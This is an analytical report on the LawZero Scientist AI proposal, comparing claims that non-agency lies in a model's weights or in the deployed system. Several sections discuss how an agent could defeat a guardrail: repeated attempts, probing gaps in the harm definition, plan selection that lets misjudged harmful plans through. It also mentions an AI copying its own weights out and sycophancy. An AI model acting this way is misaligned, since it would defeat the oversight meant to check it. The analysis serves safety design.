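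But planning ahead is different from having a preference about what one's answers cause, and the weights claim excludes only the preference. Leela's network offers little reassurance on that point, because it learned from games the program played against itself to win, and its outputs determine what happens on the board. Neither study tested whether a network trained only for accuracy uses look-ahead to choose answers for their effects, but they somewhat strengthen the inner-optimizer objection.

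### What training for action does to prediction

Training a model to act also changes how well it predicts. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Margaret Li and colleagues (2024) compared language models trained only to predict text with versions further trained on human preferences. The preference-trained versions were better at writing long, coherent replies but worse at predicting the next word of ordinary documents.

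Li and colleagues suggest that the further training leads a model to follow a rough outline. Different replies to the same prompt repeat many of the same phrases, which hold each reply together. This makes the model's own writing more consistent, but the model gives too little probability to documents without those phrases. They propose that some trade-off between predicting and acting may remain even as training methods improve, though they tested only models and methods from before mid-2024.

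This change appears in the probabilities that the network gives to ordinary text, even without an agentic scaffold. That is good evidence that training for action affects the weights themselves, but poor evidence about goals, since a narrower writing style could make predictions less accurate without any preference about outcomes. The loss of accuracy also gives LawZero a practical reason, apart from safety, to avoid building a Predictor from a finished chatbot, whose probabilities may already be less accurate.

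### Crossing models with scaffolds

Changing only the scaffold or only the weights can miss behaviour that needs a particular combination of the two. To detect it, researchers have to cross them, by running every model in every scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a standard way to analyse the results. Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, an interaction between the two and random variation between repeated runs:

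y = μ + α(model) + β(harness) + γ(model, harness) + ε.

In this invented example, each number is the percentage of runs in which a model exceeds its assigned task, measured over enough runs that random variation can be ignored.

| | Chat scaffold | Tool scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The overall average is 20. Model B averages 10 points more than that, and so does the tool scaffold. Together these would predict 40 for Model B with tools, but the actual figure is 50, so the interaction adds another 10. The model, the scaffold and the interaction each account for a third of the variation in the table, yet the high figure appears only when Model B has tools. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share, which raises that share to two-thirds, but the same reasoning would allow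 counting it as part of the model's share instead. In a case like this there is no single answer to how much of the behaviour comes from the weights.

Several studies in 2026 used crossed designs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. *ShellBench* (2026) compared eleven models in five harnesses on everyday computer tasks and recorded whether each run broke a safety rule. The table gives the percentage of variation attributed to each source in each study.

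| Study | What varies | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Whether one response is safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Whether one attempt succeeds | 2.65 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| *ShellBench* | Failure rate of a whole configuration | 75.5 | 4.7 | Not given separately |

The figures for *ShellBench* look far larger mainly because it analyzes failure rates rather than single responses. Single responses vary for many other reasons, such as question difficulty and chance, so models and scaffolds account for a smaller share of the variation. Averaging over many runs removes most of that other variation. The order within each row is more meaningful, and in all three studies the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. In *ShellBench*, models' failure rates range from 9.4 percent to 24.4 percent, while the average rates for the best and worst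 harness differ by 3 percentage points.

These averages can hide large effects in particular cases. One of the scaffolds Gringras tested, map-reduce, divides a question into parts, sends each part to a separate run of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the overall rate of safe responses from 75.9 to 68.6 percent, while the other two scaffolds lowered it by less than one point each. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, changes that nearly cancel out when averaged.

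Some of the safety loss under map-reduce came from changes to the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the list of answers when it divided a question. When Gringras restored the list on a sample from two of the benchmarks, four models regained between 40 and 91 percent of the lost safety, but Llama 4 regained none. Even without this kind of scaffold, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose across five models from 33.7 percent in multiple-choice form to 53.3 percent in open-ended form, although the two forms also used different scoring methods. A change in score under a scaffold can therefore come from a change in the question rather than in the model's disposition.

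The scaffold's share also depends on which scaffolds the researchers choose. The harnesses in *ShellBench* include Claude Code and Codex, two widely used tools for running agents on a computer. A study in which every harness gives the model internet access cannot detect the effect of removing it, however large. Comparisons that involve deliberate attacks or more varied harnesses find larger effects. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model can succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. The paper suggests that harnesses differ in how they show where an instruction came from and whether anyone authorised it. This is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context.

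Public leaderboards rarely run every model in every scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that most scaffolds appear in only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of a scaffold from that of the benchmark. Small tests that do run each model in each scaffold have too few tasks to measure the effect reliably. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, but with 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, that is a difference of only four tasks.

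It is also unclear whether more capable models depend less on their scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* provides evidence that their performance does. The scores of the two strongest models in its scaffold comparison varied by less than 2 points across scaffolds, while the weakest model's varied by 7.5, although the strongest two already solved about 96 percent of the tasks and had little room to improve. *V³AST-Bench* found the reverse for safety. Weaker models did harm in every scaffold, while a stronger model could do harm in one scaffold but not in another on the same task. If that pattern holds, a safety test in one scaffold will become less informative about a model's safety in others as models improve.

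### A test with a predictor that never learned to act

The models in the crossed studies had all learned to follow instructions, and many had also learned to use tools, so the studies compare only models trained to act. Their benchmarks measure success at tasks, resistance to attack, bias or sycophancy, but not whether a model slants its predictions to bring about some outcome. The studies found that models matter more than harnesses and that scaffolds can matter greatly, but neither finding shows whether a Predictor would have goals that it carried from one scaffold to another.

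A more relevant experiment would run models with different training histories in the same three scaffolds. It could use a predictor trained from scratch without rewards for consequences, a copy of that predictor further trained to complete tasks, a language model trained only on text, and a copy of that language model further trained as an assistant. The first scaffold would only display the model's answers, the second would pass them to code that acts on them, and the third would give the model tools, memory and an assigned goal.

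The main measurement could be the reversal test described for the copper model, which changes only what the answer will be used for and states that use in the prompt. Researchers would need many runs with varied wording to avoid mistaking the effect of a changed sentence for a response to consequences.

If the untouched predictor gave the same answers in all three scaffolds while the system with tools still pursued its assigned goal, that would support the weights claim and show that the system claim was false in the third scaffold. If the copy trained to complete tasks changed its answers in every scaffold depending on how they were used, the weights would be the source of the change. If it did so only with tools and memory present, neither the weights nor the scaffold alone would explain the change, as with Model B in the invented example. Detecting a slant that stayed the same regardless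 of use would require a separate comparison with the facts.

In the tool scaffold, a model trained only to predict may not produce commands in the required format, so it might seem well behaved because it could not do anything. The code could instead list the possible commands and ask the model to predict the result of each, much as the robot system did. The researchers could also add matched harmless tasks, as *V³AST-Bench* does, to check that a system's restraint was not just a lack of competence.

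No developer has yet built a full-scale Predictor by LawZero's method, so only the half of the experiment that uses language models is possible now. Some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after assistant training, so outsiders can study the effect of that training. This comparison would have the same limit as LawZero's suggested experiment on an existing language model, because both versions would already have learned to imitate people.

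## Who controls the scaffold once the weights exist

Whoever downloads a model's published weights also chooses the scaffold. A restriction in the scaffold's code works only while someone runs that code, but a disposition in the weights is copied with them and lasts until someone retrains the model. A user can therefore make a non-agentic system agentic without changing the weights. If the weights themselves were non-agentic at release, only further training can change that.

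### LawZero's limits on public use

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting public use to factual questions and excluding any about how agents behave. A second instance of the Scientist AI would enforce these limits by filtering queries, and would also estimate how likely each answer was to cause harm.

All of these restrictions are in the scaffold, so they would not bind a user who held the weights. Without the filter, that user could recover a text generator from the Predictor and have it imitate an expert chemist writing a recipe. The user could also use the harm estimates to search for the most harmful plan, since this requires the same probabilities as blocking that plan.

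LawZero could not easily move these protections into the weights. A downloaded chatbot keeps its trained tendency to refuse some requests, although a new scaffold or further training can weaken it. But training the Predictor to withhold harmful answers would seem to break Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A Predictor that followed the design perfectly would give an honest answer to a dangerous question whenever someone ran it without the Guardrail.

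### Four kinds of access

When people use the model through a company's interface, the weights stay on the company's servers and every query passes through its code. All of LawZero's restrictions can hold as long as the company enforces them. The company can also record queries, suspend accounts and change a rule for everyone at once. But it controls only part of the deployed system. The trading firm in the copper example asks a low-risk factual question that does not mention agents, so its query would pass the filter, and the firm's own code would trade on the answer. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's examples, which lets customers change a model's disposition without holding its weights.

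Licensed access gives approved organisations more freedom than the public has. A drug company might need to ask how often patients in a trial would skip their doses, which is a question about how agents behave. If the developer keeps the weights, it can lift the restriction on such questions and leave the others in place. If the drug company receives its own copy, the restrictions become terms of a contract. The developer can demand audits and sue over a breach, but an employee of the drug company could switch off the filter without the developer finding out for months. This arrangement depends on choosing licensees that have something to lose from a breach. Fornasiere and colleagues do not specify who should hold the weights.

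Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the restrictions. The developer can publish the filter too, and many users may leave it on because it is useful or because removing it takes effort. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot recall the copies and can enforce the licence only against people it can identify. The model's disposition remains in every copy until someone retrains that copy. This benefits honest users: a hospital can download an unslanted Predictor, run it in its own software and still get unslanted answers.

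A thief has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads published weights, and has already shown a willingness to break the law. The stolen files may not include the Explainer or the scaffold, but a capable group could write replacements. Preventing theft is therefore the developer's main protection. An AI system might also copy its own weights to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues give this as an example of a harmful event that designers could specify as H. The Guardrail could block the copying, but a copy on the outside server would have no Guardrail unless someone installed one.

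| Access | Query limits and harm filter | Monitoring | Who can retrain the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's interface | Hold while the company enforces them | By the company | The company, and customers if it sells fine-tuning |
| Licensed copy | Hold if the licensee keeps to the contract | By audit | The licensee |
| Published weights | Optional | Only where a hosting company does it | Anyone with enough computing power |
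| Stolen weights | None | None | The thief |

### Open and closed release

The table suggests that a developer who publishes weights gives up a great deal of control. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that open and closed release may differ less in safety than people suppose, because the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model in either case.

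An attacker who holds the weights can disable some defences outside the model but not others. An email scanner belongs to the recipient's email provider, so the attacker cannot switch it off. LawZero's filter belongs to the scaffold, which the attacker replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion applies to harms that somebody downstream can block. When preventing a harm depends on the developer's filter, as with the release of a recipe for a toxin, publishing the weights could make a large difference.

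They recommend judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. With many collaborators, they found that open models added little risk when used to automate searches for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk when used to create non-consensual intimate images. The essay dates from 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the finding on cybersecurity may not hold for current models. By the same standard, the risk of publishing a Predictor would depend on how much it could do that freely available models could not. A Predictor good enough to speed up science would probably add more risk than a weak one, even if neither had any goals.

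Narayanan and Kapoor say monitoring is a notable potential advantage of closed models. A company that receives every query can search past queries for malicious use, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some attackers. They add that developers had published too little to show how well this works. They also suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Because large models need expensive hardware, many people use open models through hosting companies, so this rule would restore some oversight. It would not cover a group that ran the weights on its own computers.

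Monitoring queries would be less useful for detecting agency than for detecting misuse. The copper-trading system sends its provider one harmless question every hour, and the provider can't tell from those queries whether a person reads the answers or a program trades on them. The provider could ask customers to declare how they use the answers, but it would have to check those declarations some other way.

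### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Restrictions on the scaffold also fail if the people who control it decide to remove them. This worry is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that was trying to find a way to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the group had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore.

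Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the result in a form the user can understand, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no motivation and no reason to trick its user.

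Whether software displays its results or executes them is a property of the system, and Karnofsky specified that by Google Maps he meant the complete software package. His conclusion about trickery also needs something like the claim that non-agency belongs to the weights. That conclusion follows for a route planner whose programmers wrote the scoring rule. But if a trained network does the scoring, removing the instruction to execute does not show that the scores are free of slant.

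Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His proposal therefore depends on who controls whether an agent is launched. He also expected tools to gain some autonomy. A tool might at first only suggest what data to collect, and people could remove some of the human reviews once its suggestions had proved sound. Each removal would be a small change to the scaffold, but together they could turn a tool into something close to an agent.

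The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software could only double its speed, and the firm could go faster only by removing the supervisor. The second is that people may stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, many wins came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

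Gwern also questions how much it protects anyone if a tool only displays an action and doesn't execute it. A route planner can change the traffic across a city, even though it controls no traffic lights, because so many drivers carry out the directions it displays.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A medical trial that adapts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need, and a learning program can benefit from choosing which data to study and how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

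The economic argument is a problem for the claim that non-agency belongs to the deployed system, since a company can replace a human supervisor with code without changing the weights. The argument about intelligence gives developers a reason to change the weights too, by training the network on the results of its actions, so it is a problem for the claim that non-agency belongs to the weights. Gwern says YouTube has already made this kind of change, replacing a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning.

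Companies now sell language-model agents widely, which supports the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, attributes these sales to business sense and user demand. The argument about intelligence is less certain because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas real training can improve one ability while weakening another. Margaret Li and colleagues, for example, found that models trained on human preferences became worse at predicting ordinary text.

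Even an honest tool could add to the pressure to run it as an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. Similarly, a Predictor comparing business plans could correctly estimate that the plan most likely to succeed was to run the Predictor in a loop with access to a bank account. It could give that answer without any hidden goal, and the owner would have a good reason to follow it.

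### LawZero's answer

Bengio and colleagues accept that competitive AI systems may have to run searches, gather information and adapt as they work, but they say the agency for this can come from explicit scaffold code or from people, while the Predictor stays unchanged. To answer a question about a new drug, for example, the Scaffold could search a medical database, pass the results through contextualization and add them to the Predictor's context. If a learned component has to choose which searches to run, its training should reward searches that bring the Predictor's estimates closer to the posterior, not searches that have some desired effect on the world.

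This answers much of the economic argument. A company that wants an agent can build one around a Predictor, and an auditor can read the goal in the code. The robot arm that planned with a video predictor shows that this arrangement can work on simple tasks. But the result is an agent, so this answer gives up the claim that the deployed system is not one. The arrangement helps only if the company writes goals and limits that people would approve of and keeps them in place under commercial pressure. Someone who stole the weights could write an equally explicit scaffold with a harmful goal.

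It is a weaker answer to the argument about intelligence. Bengio and colleagues say that designing a Scientist AI agent is beyond the scope of their paper, and that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would take it outside the setting they analysed. A rival willing to train it that way might get a better agent. If the advantage were small, companies might give it up in return for weights they could trust. Nobody has measured the advantage, because no full-scale Predictor exists.

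### Adding agentic behaviour by fine-tuning

Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further, and learning to act may take few examples. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model, on only 78 recordings of completed tasks in software development and research. Four doctoral students made the recordings by working with GPT-5 in a command-line tool. Each recording contains the model's reasoning, its tool use and the results, and the average length is 42,400 tokens.

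Fine-tuning on the recordings raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. It raised a smaller version's score from 17.0 to 34.3 percent. Larger datasets from other sources were less effective. Training GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples of coding agents raised its score only to 47.8 percent, and training it on 7,610 examples of web agents lowered its score to 36.7 percent.

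The improvement was mostly on AgencyBench, which covers the same two kinds of work as the recordings. On seven other measures, taken without the command-line tool, the average rose only from 48.7 to 50.0 percent. Xiao and colleagues also report that access to the tool raised the fine-tuned model's average from 50.0 to 57.2 percent, but only the higher figure includes AgencyBench. On the seven shared measures, their results average about 46 percent with the tool and 50 percent without it. The model seems to have learned from the recordings to do certain kinds of work in a certain scaffold, and to have improved much less elsewhere.

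The experiment does not show that 78 examples would turn a pure predictor into an agent, because the starting model, GLM-4.5, could already call tools reliably. Xiao and colleagues describe it as one of a group of models designed for agentic use, so the 78 recordings may have drawn out or refined abilities from earlier training. A LawZero Predictor returns the probability of a statement, so an attacker would first have to build a text generator from it or retrain it to produce commands. That might take far more data, although a network that predicts people well would already contain much of the knowledge needed.

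AgencyBench also measures competence at assigned tasks, which is different from having goals. But the training method still matters to whether non-agency belongs to the weights, because Xiao and colleagues trained the model to imitate another agent, which LawZero considers one way networks acquire goals. They also repeated each task until it succeeded, so the recordings were selected for success. A Predictor trained this way would no longer have the training history on which LawZero's safety argument depends, even if it answered factual questions the same way.

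When weights have been published or stolen, the developer's evidence about the model's disposition applies only to the original file. A customer who gets a copy from someone else can compare it with the developer's file. If the weights differ, the customer has to test the disposition again.

### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) separates models from systems much as this debate does. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, states that AI models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act's definition of a system includes software that infers how to produce predictions, so a Scientist AI that only answered questions would probably still count as a system.

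Under the EU AI Act, the duties attached to a system depend largely on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while the same weights in a program that suggests recipes would not be. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, and those rules still apply when a model becomes part of a system. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk and keep the model secure. Developers who publish weights under an open licence are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

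The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on models, covers affordances rather than leaving them to whoever builds the system. Its chapter on safety and security lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as possible sources of systemic risk. Propensities are tendencies in behaviour, such as seeking power or colluding with other AI systems, and correspond closely to what this report calls disposition. Affordances include access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the way the developer releases the model. The list of risk sources also includes how easily someone could steal the model or remove its guardrails.

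A developer that followed the Code could not rely only on the claim that the weights are non-agentic, because even good evidence about the model's propensities would not cover its affordances. It also could not rely only on a promise to keep the model away from tools, particularly if it planned to publish the weights. It would have to consider what other people could connect to them.

The law applies less well to people who change a model after release. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Large models train on trillions of tokens, while the LIMI recordings contain about 3.3 million. A company that used so little data to train a published Predictor to act would fall far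 below the threshold. It could still have duties for the system it built, but it would not normally have to assess the new propensities as a model provider.

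## Which claim each use of a Scientist AI needs

A claim about the Predictor's weights covers most of the risk in some uses of a Scientist AI and little of it in others, so any assessment has to begin with the intended use. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of other people's AI agents, and helping researchers build even more capable AI safely. They also urged developers and policymakers to favour non-agentic systems over agents. Bengio has since added a fourth use, as the core of a new agent.

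### How the proposal changed

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented the Scientist AI as a replacement for agents in much of science. They argued that it could generate hypotheses and design experiments without human-like agency, and called their proposal "trustworthy and safe by design". One safeguard was to ask for forecasts about an imagined world where the Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence, so that no forecast could fulfil itself. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead forecasts the effects of its own answers, and the Scaffold makes any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. This makes the forecasts more useful but makes safety depend more on the Scaffold's code.

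The Scientist AI plan included agents early on. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggested that non-agentic AI might be a first step towards safe agents. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, from November 2025, he called the Predictor "only a piece of the puzzle" and said that researchers would eventually have to design the agents too.

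In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he could have communicated the Scientist AI idea better, because his presentations had focused on predictors without goals while companies were building agents. He described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail. He said that both the Predictor and the agentic version would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of their own accord.

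The July paper by Bengio and colleagues makes a narrower claim. Its formal argument covers only misalignment that arises within a single Predictor. It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor and systems in which several Predictors interact. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. The 2025 paper made its broader case without equations, so some of the narrowing probably comes from working out exactly what the argument can support.

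### From one safe answer to a safe deployment

A Scientist AI in real use would give many answers, and the Guardrail checks them one at a time. Even a Predictor that matched the ideal posterior exactly could therefore be part of an unsafe system, if many small risks added up. To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call guardrail adequacy:

a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe.

According to the paper, the Guardrail's rule does not guarantee that a whole deployment guarded by the ideal posterior raises the log-odds of the harmful event, H, by no more than the limit the designers chose. Someone has to check or assume this for each harmful event and each kind of deployment.

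If the assumption fails, the ideal posterior itself counts as dangerous, and most Predictors close to it probably do too. The theorem would then give no reassurance, because it depends on dangerous Predictors being rare at every level of loss. More training would not help, since it would bring the Predictor closer to an unsafe target.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Before the system answers any questions, the probability of harm is one in a million. The Guardrail withholds any answer that would add 0.02 or more to the log-odds, and the designers allow the whole deployment to add 3, which would multiply the odds by about 20. The system then releases 1,000 answers, each of which adds 0.01. Every answer passes its own check. If the additions sum, the final log-odds are

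ln(0.000001 / 0.999999) + 1,000 × 0.01 = −13.8 + 10 = −3.8,

which is a probability of about 2 percent. A single answer raises the probability only from 1 in a million to 1.01 in a million, but together the answers make harm more than 20,000 times as likely.

Adding up the increases in log-odds assumes that every answer multiplies the odds by about 1.01, however high they already are. If each answer instead went to a different person and created a separate one-in-a-hundred-million chance of harm, 1,000 answers would raise the total probability from one in a million to about 11 in a million. The log-odds would rise by only 2.4, which is within the limit. Answers that repeat the same information might add even less. But two answers that are harmless separately could be dangerous together, for example if each contained half of a recipe for a toxin.

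A record of earlier queries, which the paper makes optional, would help with the recipe because the Predictor could consider the first half when judging the second. The record would not prevent the slow rise in the first version of the example, because the Guardrail compares releasing each answer only with withholding that answer, not with withholding every answer from the start.

Bengio and colleagues leave the designers of each deployment to establish how the risks of single releases combine. If the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the risks that each release adds, designers could divide the total limit equally among the releases. In the example, each answer could then add at most 0.003, so the Guardrail would block all 1,000. Or the system could keep a running total of the added risk and stop after releasing the first 300 answers. Either method becomes harder to use as a service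 grows. With a million answers, an equal share of the limit would be 0.000003, which is probably much smaller than the error in the Predictor's estimates.

### What the four uses require

| Use | Weights | Scaffold | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on another agent | No slant that hides harm | Checks every action and responds safely when it blocks one | The agent cannot bypass or alter the guardrail | Reliable even when an agent searches for errors |
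| Answers for researchers | No slant towards any outcome | Screens answers and limits their combined risk | Users are unlikely to misuse the answers | Good on new scientific questions |
| Core of a new agent | No slant in forecasts of what actions would do | Goals, limits, memory and search are safe in combination | Only trusted people can change the goals and limits | Reliable for the plans that the code selects |
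| Policy of building predictors instead of agents | No learned goals in any widely used Predictor | Nobody turns the systems into agents | Rules bind every capable developer and protect the weights | Good enough to compete with agents |

All four uses need the weights claim, but only the second and fourth also need the system claim, that the deployed system does not pursue goals by acting on the world. The first and third include an agent by design, so their safety depends on keeping that agent within limits.

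### A guardrail on another agent

In this use, the Predictor estimates the harm from actions proposed by an agent that somebody else trained. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the two kinds of monitor companies now have for this job both have weaknesses. A small network trained to recognise harm may be less capable than the agent, which could find a way past it. A full language model may be capable enough, but its training may have given it goals of its own, so he compared it to a prison guard who can be corrupted. A Predictor without learned goals would have no reason to approve the agent's harmful actions. If the weights claim were false, the Predictor might approve harmful actions that served its own goal, and the operator could not rely on it to check the agent.

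An honest monitor can still make mistakes, and an agent may look for them. Suppose the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that proposed a single harmful action would almost certainly fail. If it could try 10,000 versions, and the mistakes were independent, its chance of getting at least one through would be

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.63.

LawZero argues formally that dangerous Predictors are likely to be rare, because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of errors. Here the errors don't need to be coordinated, because the agent can use whichever ones it finds. The 2026 paper excludes both honest mistakes and adversarial queries, so its theorem gives little assurance about this case.

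Bengio acknowledged the problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" because there will always be some way past any guardrail. He proposes that the system also estimate how reliable each answer is, and reject an action when its estimate of the harm is unreliable. This would not catch wrong estimates that the system rates as reliable. The scaffold could also limit the number of attempts, hide the estimates from the agent and alert a person after several refusals.

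The agent may also search for gaps in H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable if the Guardrail screens the answers of a Predictor that is not searching for gaps. But an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might find a harmful action that H does not cover.

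Writing H in ordinary language reduces this risk. If a word such as "harm" has several plausible meanings, the Predictor can allow for all of them, and Bengio expects the resulting uncertainty to make the Guardrail reject more actions. People still have to decide which harms to list. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio said this should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one.

Blocking an action can also cause harm, although the formal rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records and has deleted the old copy before making the new one available. If the guardrail blocks the next step, doctors may have no records. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a conservative default action for such situations, and that the risk of doing nothing requires a separate analysis.

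The formal argument may not cover the first guardrails of this kind, since it applies only to a Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects an early version not to meet some of the theorem's conditions but thinks it would probably be good enough for a guardrail. The evidence for such a version would have to come from tests of its honesty. If it started as an ordinary language model, it might also have kept goals from its earlier training, which is the weakness Bengio sees in current monitors.

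A guardrail less intelligent than the agent might still be useful if it made different mistakes. Wiblin pointed out that such a monitor could serve as an independent judge if developers had built it very differently from the agent. Bengio agreed, and he thinks a guardrail may need less computing power than the agent it checks because predicting harm is a narrower task.

### A tool for answering researchers' questions

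Of the four uses, a system that only answers questions is the closest to what the 2026 paper analyses. The weights claim would exclude, for example, a Predictor that slanted its answers to win more funding for AI. For most researchers, though, ordinary error is the more likely problem. Suppose a chemist asks whether a compound damages the liver, and the available data contain no sign of a rare reaction. The ideal posterior gives a low probability of damage, the Predictor matches it, and the chemist's company begins a trial in which patients fall ill. This outcome is consistent with the formal argument, which measures safety by the posterior and not by the facts. Laboratories would still have to replicate results and test compounds in stages.

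Some critics doubt that a system that only observes can do science well. For example, people who take a vitamin supplement may be healthier because it works, or because healthy people are more likely to buy it. Both explanations could fit the same survey equally well, but an agent could run a trial to find out which is right. The criticism is correct about data that contain no experiments and come with no assumptions about cause and effect. But the scientific record contains many experiments, and even assuming only that causes come before effects rules out some explanations. A system that only observes is more limited on questions that no existing experiment can answer.

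Bengio's response is to separate predicting from existing knowledge and deciding what to find out next. He told 80,000 Hours that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate the information gain of an experiment, which is how much its result would be expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under the first theory, experiment A has a 0.9 chance of a positive result, and under the second a 0.1 chance. For experiment B the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected gains, in bits, are

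A: 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53

B: 1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.03.

A scientist can use the Predictor's probabilities to choose the more informative experiment without giving the system any way to act. If code makes the choice and a robotic laboratory runs the experiment, the system becomes an agent whose goal is to acquire information. Bengio accepts this, and would add a guardrail against experiments that hurt people. So the 2025 claim that designing experiments requires no agency is plausible, but somebody or something with agency has to carry them out.

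The premises matter most when the research is about AI itself. Bengio worries that an AI system used to design its successors could put hidden flaws in code too complicated for people to read fully. Researchers who can't check the code have to rely on the weights claim, because a slanted answer could affect the design of a more powerful system without anyone noticing. Even an honest Predictor might misjudge whether the new system was safe, and a single mistake of that kind could cause serious harm.

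### The core of a new agent

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that once a Predictor exists, people can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Code that asks this about many actions and chooses the best one is an agent. Wiblin noted that critics once saw the ease of this conversion as a weakness of the plan. Bengio now proposes to make the conversion deliberately, so the claim that the deployed system is not an agent no longer applies.

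Choosing the best plan can turn rare mistakes into common ones. In an invented example, an agent's code considers 1,000 safe plans and 1,000 harmful ones. Each safe plan has a 0.5 chance of success, while each harmful plan has a 0.8 chance because it breaks rules that slow the safe plans down. The Predictor estimates success correctly but fails to recognise the harm in 0.5 percent of the harmful plans, so the guardrail removes 995 of them and leaves 5. The code then selects the plan most likely to succeed, which is always one of those 5, even though no component has a hidden goal.

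Bengio proposes to solve this by training the policy, the part that chooses actions, together with the guardrail. One network would answer both kinds of question, and its training would avoid optimising the policy wherever the harm estimates were uncertain. In the example, this would work if the system assigned high uncertainty to its unreliable estimates for the 5 plans. If it assigned high confidence to wrong estimates, the code would still choose one of the plans. Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could provide guarantees for such an agent, but the July paper does not extend the theorem to agents of this kind.

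The agent would also need practical knowledge, such as what clicking a certain button on a web page does. Bengio would train it on records of what agents did and what followed, without rewarding it for success, and retrain it as new observations came in. The paper's rule against rewarding consequences permits this if the observations enter a later training run as ordinary data. But the agent's own actions would then influence which observations its successor learned from. The formal argument depends on nobody having selected the data to steer the outcome, and the designers would have to show that the agent's choices had not steered it either.

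#### The objection about success

Another criticism is that the proposal does not address what would happen if it worked. If someone asked a very capable Scientist AI how to cure cancer, the most promising plan might include building an AI agent to do the research. Anyone who followed that plan would face the alignment problem that LawZero set out to avoid. The Scientist AI could give this answer honestly and without a hidden goal, as with the business plan that involved running the Predictor in a loop.

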